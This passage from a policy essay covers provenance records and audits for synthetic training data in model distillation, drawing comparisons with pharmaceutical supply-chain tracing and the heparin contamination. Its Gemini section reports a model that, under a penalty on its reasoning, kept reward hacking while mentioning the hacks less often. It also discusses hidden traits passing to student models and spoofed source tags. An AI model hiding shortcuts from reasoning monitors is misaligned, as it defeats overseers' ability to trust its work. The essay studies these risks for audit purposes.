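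Escrow can limit who reads the records. The developer encrypts each record and deposits a copy with an independent organization. It deposits the key with a second organization, which releases the key only on agreed conditions, such as a court order or a serious incident. A thief would have to break into both organizations to read the deposited copies. The developer could still deposit a false or useless record, so an auditor should occasionally open a few and check them.

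Putting everyone's complete records in one database would be more expensive. Nabiyeva and Wu modelled a hypothetical drug supply chain and found that central databases cost 67% to 96% more over ten years than the cheapest design, which left the data with each company. They still favoured a central database run by manufacturers because they expected it to be more reliable. Custody records probably don't need a central database, because a small central log of hashes can reveal later changes to the records while the bulky, sensitive records themselves stay with their owners.

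In Europe, drug companies and their trading partners run the repositories, and the European Commission reports that they have sometimes had disputes over the use of the data. The regulation entitles national authorities to a full audit trail, but in practice they can't immediately get one that crosses a border. A contract that gives auditors access to custody records should therefore specify what they may see and how quickly.

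### Who would pay

A large laboratory could easily afford a million dollars, but volunteers who release a dataset of 50,000 synthetic examples have no record keeper and perhaps no budget. Storing their prompts and answers takes only about 200 MB. At the rate assumed above, however, adding proper records to their one generation program would take four weeks, which may be longer than they spent on the dataset.

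Small pharmacies had a similar difficulty. Seven of the 24 pharmacies that began the 2020 pilot dropped out because they didn't have enough staff. Most pharmacists in the study wanted to comply but didn't know the requirements. US law now requires the FDA to consider whether small pharmacies can afford the software and equipment and fit them into their work. The agency must also provide a way to request a waiver for economic hardship.

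The EU gave small manufacturers no such exemption, although the Commission expected the cost to hit them harder. It reasoned that exempting companies by size could endanger patients. About 90% of the companies that hold EU marketing licences are small or medium-sized, so an exemption would have covered most licence holders.

An exemption for volunteer dataset makers would do more damage than the one for small pharmacies. A pharmacy is at the end of the supply chain, so everyone before it can still keep good records, but a volunteer is often at the beginning. If 50 developers train on a dataset whose teacher model nobody recorded, all 50 will have incomplete records, however much they spend on them.

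A shorter record would be better than an exemption. Bolin points out that even exempt pharmacies must know their suppliers and where their tracing data is, though they can use manual methods. A volunteer could likewise fill in a short form with the exact version of the teacher model, the system prompt, the source of the questions, the settings and the filters, writing "unknown" where necessary. This might take an hour if the volunteer does it while generating the data.

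Someone else could do the technical work. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pharmacy Implementation of the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2014) suggested that wholesalers might manage tracing data for pharmacies. A site that hosts datasets could likewise compute the hashes and keep the log, and a company that sells a model's answers could attach a signed receipt to each batch. Large developers benefit from free datasets, so they could reasonably pay for these shared tools, much as drug manufacturers pay for Europe's repositories. If they don't, a strict rule might lead volunteers to stop publishing.

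### The savings from starting early

Staff time falls most if recording begins before generation. An engineer writing a new program can have it save the checkpoint, prompt, settings and counts. If that takes one week instead of four, records for 20 programs cost $120,000 instead of $480,000. Connecting suppliers also costs less if the developer puts the required fields in the contract before a vendor generates anything. Otherwise the vendor may have to reconstruct that information or charge for running the job again.

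Early recording also makes replay checks cheaper and more conclusive, because the auditor has the seeds and the original tokens. A developer that didn't save the seeds can't recover them later and has to rely on weaker tests. However, early recording does little to reduce storage costs, and it makes the confidentiality problem slightly worse because there are more records to protect.

During the small-pharmacy pilot, bottles without the new barcodes gradually disappeared as pharmacies used up old stock. But synthetic datasets don't run out or expire, and people keep copying them into new ones, so a developer that starts keeping perfect records today may still be training on undocumented data years from now.

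## What could an audit of the records establish?

Custody records could support at least five kinds of audit. Most of these use the same fields, so a company with complete records could run all five, but one that kept only a list of generators could do little more than compare that list with its own press releases.

| Audit | Fields it needs | Finding it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling counts | The server's own log of requests, with question numbers and seeds; examples kept, rejected and loaded in training | Every example is in a shard, in a file of rejects or in an explained loss |
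| Tracing a model back | Each model's starting checkpoint and shards; the inputs and outputs of each merge; the generator, grader and base model for each run | Which models a student descends from |
| Tracing a fault forward | The same fields for every model the company has trained, plus everyone who received a shard | Which models and customers the fault may have reached |
| Checking a public disclosure | The dated text of the disclosure; the product name and release date of each checkpoint | Whether the published account matches the records |
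| Checking licence terms | The provider, dates and terms in force for each generator; the source of the prompts | Which terms applied to which examples |

Each audit can also give a clean result when something is wrong.

### Finding the 10,000 missing examples

T's generation record leaves 10,000 of its 2,000,000 examples unaccounted for. T answered each customer question 50 times, and the server logged the question number and seed of every request. The auditor can cross off each request whose answer is in a shard or a file of rejects, then examine the rest.

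Suppose 9,400 of the missing answers came from consecutive requests on 8 March, one each for 9,400 different questions. The gap ends when staff replaced the older software, so the restart probably wiped answers that the server hadn't saved yet. The other 600 are all 50 answers to each of 12 questions, spread over the whole run. A crash wouldn't lose answers in that pattern, so somebody must have removed them. An engineer explains that the customers who asked those 12 questions withdrew their permission, and that she deleted the answers by hand without logging it. If the customers' requests are on file, the company can correct the record to show 9,400 answers lost and 600 deleted on request.

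The auditor still has to check whether any missing answer reached a training set without passing the filters. No missing answer reached S1 that way, because S1's training software loaded 2,000,000 examples on each pass, all from files whose hashes match the merge record. Rerunning T with the 9,400 recorded seeds would give a rough idea of what the missing answers contained, and would cost less than $20 at the prices assumed earlier.

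The counts would also have balanced if a contractor had replaced 5,000 of T's answers with a competitor's, though comparing hashes with those logged at generation would reveal the swap. Neither check would show whether someone had copied the answers.

### Tracing S2 back to its teachers

The auditor hashes S2's weights, finds the training entry with the same hash, and follows the links back through S1 and the merged files to the generation records for T and B. The auditor can then report that S2 descends from S1, T, B, M and N, and that it shares a base model with T but not with B.

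This trace is only as complete as the records. If B learned from a third company's model and the vendor didn't mention it, B will look like an original source. Each entry should therefore distinguish "no teacher" from "teacher unknown", and the auditor should list every branch that ends in an unknown. Even a careful company will have some unknowns. M's pretraining text probably included chatbot answers from the public web, and nobody can list all the models that produced them.

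### Tracing a fault in T forward

Suppose a new test reveals that T recommends an illegal tax scheme when a question mentions a family business. The company now needs T's descendants, which are all the models that have T among their ancestors:

$$D(T)=\{y : T\in A(y)\}=\{S1,S2\}$$

T generated 60% of the examples that trained S1 and none of those that trained S2. An auditor who searched each model's list of generators for T would flag S1 but clear S2, whose list contains only S1. But S1 may have learned the bad advice from T and repeated it in the 500,000 answers that trained S2. Hidden traits can also pass down a chain of student models, so S2 needs testing even if those answers look fine.

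Each entry lists a model's sources but not its descendants, so to find the descendants the auditor has to search every training entry and transfer record the company holds. The search leads to the contractor who received 200,000 mixed examples, about 120,000 of them from T. The company can warn the contractor but can't see which models the contractor trained on them. The auditor will also miss any model that T graded, unless the training entries list graders.

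A fault can also begin in the teacher's own training, so a training entry, like a generation record, needs a field for known deviations. In October 2026, Google described a real deviation in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, had accidentally been applied to a model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa use this case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

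*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the fault, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

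This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so there is no sign that the fault spread. But suppose a developer had used the model as a teacher and collected its reasoning traces. A filter that searched for talk of cheating would have rated the later traces as cleaner than the earlier ones. The student would have learned from reasoning that didn't mention many of the shortcuts the teacher took, and nothing in the student's own training entry would have looked wrong.

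The teacher's training entry should therefore state what the penalty affected, when, and in which checkpoints, and every descendant's record should link to that entry. If the developer discovers the fault later, it should add a dated notice to the log instead of editing the old entry. An auditor who follows the link from a student's record would know not to treat clean reasoning as good evidence of honest work.

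### Comparing a disclosure with the records

Suppose the company publishes a statement about S2's training data, on the EU form or elsewhere. The records would support a claim that S1 generated all the synthetic data, but not a claim that no other company's model contributed to S2, because B generated 40% of the examples that trained S1. The company might defend the second claim by saying that it meant only direct contributions. An auditor should therefore check the exact wording against S2's whole ancestry.

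A match is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the company wrote both documents. If an engineer forgot to record B, both would omit it. The auditor may also miss an error if the company sold three checkpoints under one name and the statement gives only that name, because the name doesn't show whether the faulty checkpoint generated the data.

### Checking the licence terms

For B's 800,000 examples, the auditor needs the vendor's contract, the licence for N and the terms that applied when B generated the answers. The company should save a copy of those terms, because a link will show only the provider's current version. Suppose N's licence forbids using its outputs, or those of models built on it, to train a competing product. The auditor could then establish that 40% of S1's training examples came from B, on particular dates, under that restriction.

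Lawyers would have to decide whether a tax assistant competes with N and whether the restriction follows the data through S1 to S2. An auditor who looks only at S2's direct generator, S1, will not discover that these questions arise, because S1 belongs to the company and has no outside terms. An auditor will also wrongly find no restriction if the vendor named a permissively licensed model but used another.

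The audit also needs to check the prompts, since T's prompts came from customers. The 12 customers who withdrew permission would want to know whether the company deleted their questions along with the answers.

### How contaminated heparin passed its checks

Manufacturers extract heparin, a blood thinner used in surgery and dialysis, from pig intestines. In early January 2008, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Investigators first suspected a medical device. About two days after receiving the reports, the CDC found that the reactions were possibly connected to heparin from Baxter, one of the two main US manufacturers, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010). Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January, after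 patients' reactions, rather than an audit of batch records, had revealed the problem.

The FDA took until 17 March to identify the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered version of a cheap dietary supplement. The contaminant cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, according to an FDA official cited in the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008) for a US House hearing. FDA officials believe somebody added it to save money.

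Routine tests missed the contaminant because it also prevents clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the standard screening measured potency, on the assumption that contaminated heparin would be too weak to pass. A developer who filters T's answers only for accuracy similarly assumes that a faulty teacher will give wrong answers.

The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, that the FDA had never inspected. In 2004 Baxter applied to switch to this plant, which belonged to a joint venture of Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), from one in Wisconsin. An FDA chemist requesting an inspection chose "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a pull-down menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the correct unique numbers for the application and for the plant's file, but the software didn't compare them with the name. The FDA had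 inspected Changzhou Pharmaceutical's plant in 2002, so the official who handled the request decided no visit was necessary.

An FDA official called the mix-up an "isolated situation", according to the trade magazine PharmTech. But the agency's data on foreign plants were generally poor. Crosse testified in *Drug Safety* (2008) that one FDA database listed about 3,000 foreign plants registered to sell drugs in the US, while another listed about 6,800 that had offered drugs for import. The two databases couldn't exchange information, so staff had to compare them by hand. For synthetic data, the equivalent of the mix-up would be entering the right checkpoint hash beside the wrong product name. Software could easily reject such an entry if someone has registered which name belongs to which hash.

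The subcommittee's staff accepted that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected an ingredient that appeared in the supply in 2007, although it might have exposed other weaknesses at the plant, so they didn't blame the whole disaster on the menu. Two audits of the same plant can also produce very different results. Baxter's own auditors visited in September 2007 and later closed out the problems they had found. Five months after that visit, FDA inspectors found deficiencies so serious that the agency blocked the plant's exports to the US.

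The FDA never found the original source of the contamination. Small workshops extracted crude heparin, and consolidators combined the workshops' lots before selling to companies like SPL, much as a shuffled merge combines shards. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and didn't allow a criminal investigation there. One consolidator refused to let inspectors walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA classified that inspection as "no action indicated", the same category it used for plants where inspectors had found nothing wrong. An auditor of custody records should have a separate category for "access refused".

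Stored heparin samples turned out to be more useful than the paperwork. Companies tested them and found contamination from as early as May 2006, more than a year before the outbreak. This is also a reason to keep T's raw outputs, including the rejected ones.

The FDA worked with 15 other companies to recall at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices. The subcommittee's staff put the number of deaths associated with the drug at 81 or more, and *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts it at over 100 in North America alone. The FDA couldn't show that contaminated heparin had caused any particular death. GAO found that only 13 of 94 death reports included a lot number. The FDA judged that heparin was a "probable or likely" cause of three deaths, but those reports had no lot numbers, so it couldn't tell whether the heparin was contaminated. Even complete records wouldn't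 have settled every case, because many of the patients were already very ill.

### Batches kept out of the record

In July 2019 an FDA inspector arrived at Yibin Lihao Bio-technical, a Chinese heparin maker that wanted to supply the US. Staff told the inspector that the plant hadn't started production and was only testing equipment. Meanwhile, an employee was taking a drum out of the warehouse. It held two batches of crude heparin that the plant had made two days earlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *Chinese heparin maker tried to sneak proof of its unapproved APIs*.

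The company later admitted that it had failed to provide complete and timely records for the two batches, and blamed poor record-keeping. In its warning letter, the FDA (2020) demanded a complete reconciliation of every drug the plant had distributed, with batch numbers, quantities, shipping dates and destinations. Staff gave a false account of production and the records were incomplete, but nobody seems to have forged a batch record. An auditor who checked only whether the records agreed with each other might have found nothing wrong, because a missing record can't conflict with the rest.

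Physical evidence exposed the missing batches, and an AI auditor could look for similar evidence in measurements of processor use and in bills from the company's cloud provider or electricity supplier. If the logged generation and training runs account for only 80% of the computing time, the auditor should ask about the other 20%. The company could still hide a small run among ordinary customer requests, and distillation runs are often small, so no audit can establish that the records are complete.

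A record can also mislead even when every entry is true. When heparin batches at another Chinese company, Dongying Tiandong Pharmaceutical, failed a test for material from cattle and related animals, the company repeatedly took new samples until one passed. The FDA found this after an October 2015 inspection, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A developer could similarly rerun a safety test until a model passes and log only the last result. Custody records should therefore include failed tests and their dates.

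### Did T cause the fault?

Suppose S1 also recommends the illegal scheme. Its records show that it trained on T's answers, but they can't show that S1 learned the advice from those answers. B might have given the same advice, or M might have learned it from the public web.

A developer could test this by training another copy of M on the same mixture, with T's 1,200,000 examples replaced by the same number from a teacher without the fault. Removing T's examples would be a worse test, because the new student would also have less than half as much data. If the scheme disappears in several such runs and persists in repeats of the original, T's answers are very probably the cause. Training this many models is expensive, so a developer could hardly do it for every complaint.

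DebugLM is an attempt to get a quicker answer by building the link into the model. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each training dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on both:

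$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the tagged form. Afterwards, a developer who puts the trigger before a question gets an answer followed by the tag of the dataset from which the model supposedly learned it. Without the trigger, the model answers normally.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, four for instruction tuning and one for a later round of reinforcement learning. On questions held out from training, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate model with only 1 billion parameters, trained to guess the dataset from the output, was right about 98% of the time. DebugLM had a clearer advantage when the answer was a single letter, because outside methods had almost no text to work with. It also worked well with much finer tags, including 199 for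 individual fictitious authors.

Mo and colleagues also tested questions whose answers drew on two sources. They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. DebugLM scored above 99%, but this scoring doesn't penalize wrong tags that appear alongside the right ones. An investigator with ten responses might still have to rule out several datasets that the answer didn't draw on.

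A correct tag doesn't prove a cause either. The five datasets covered different subjects, such as medical questions and facts about fictitious authors, so a model could often choose the tag by recognizing the subject. T and B both answered questions about tax forms, so their answers would be harder to tell apart. Hidden traits would be even harder, and the experiments didn't test for them.

Developers also can't add DebugLM to a finished model, since it has to be part of training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone trains a model to give false tags. An auditor could reasonably use a tag to decide which shards to examine first, but its meaning depends on the custody record. If a vendor supplied a competitor's answers under B's name, the model would learn to label them as B's.

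### What to do with S1 and S2

A drug company can physically isolate a suspect lot. In November 2008, US marshals seized contaminated heparin that one company held under quarantine. They checked that the stock was consistent with the FDA's counts from May and September, and a waste company destroyed it the following March. Our AI developer can quarantine T's shards, the 20 mixed files and S1's 500,000 answers in much the same way, though it has to trust the contractor to delete any copies. But it can't isolate what S1 learned from T, so it has to choose among retesting, retraining, unlearning and withdrawal.

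Retesting takes the least work and should come first. The testers would ask S1 and S2 about family businesses, both with and without the system prompt from training. If a model recommended the scheme in one answer in 1,000, a test of 3,000 answers would miss it only about 5% of the time. A clean result would make a failure rate that high unlikely, but only for questions like the ones the testers chose. It would be weak evidence against a fault that appears only with a trigger the testers didn't try. Neither this test nor perfect records can establish that S1 is safe in general.

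Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The company can start again from M, which T never influenced, but it needs a sound teacher before it can retrain S1, and a sound S1 before it can generate new data for S2. At the prices assumed earlier, and with about 500 tokens for each question and answer, replacing T's original 2,000,000 answers would cost roughly $2,000. Training and testing the new models would probably cost far more.

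The company could skip the new teacher and retrain S1 on B's 800,000 examples alone, but it should first find out whether B has the same fault. The FDA faced this problem when it turned to APP Pharmaceuticals, the other main US manufacturer, to replace Baxter's heparin. It learned that APP's primary supplier had links to contaminated heparin in other countries, and investigated before concluding that APP's US products were clean.

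Unlearning means training S1 further to suppress what it learned from T. It may cost less than starting again, but it is hard to confirm that the behaviour is gone rather than harder to trigger. Mo and colleagues cite earlier work in which patched failures came back when the inputs changed or someone tried to provoke them.

DebugLM includes an alternative that doesn't change the weights. The developer puts a dataset's tag before each question, and the model refuses questions associated with that dataset. In the tests, it refused nearly all of the questions it was supposed to refuse and almost none of the others. This would work poorly for S1. T's answers covered the same subject as the product, so S1 would probably refuse most of its customers' questions.

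The company can switch off a hosted S1 in minutes, faster than any drug can be withdrawn, but it can't recall weights it has released for download. Customers may also depend on the model. In February 2008 Baxter wanted to recall nearly all its heparin, but the FDA had it wait until APP could supply the market, since a shortage would also have endangered patients. Meanwhile, the FDA advised doctors to use the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch patients closely. The company could similarly keep S1 running for a few weeks while it trains a replacement, with a person checking every answer about family businesses.
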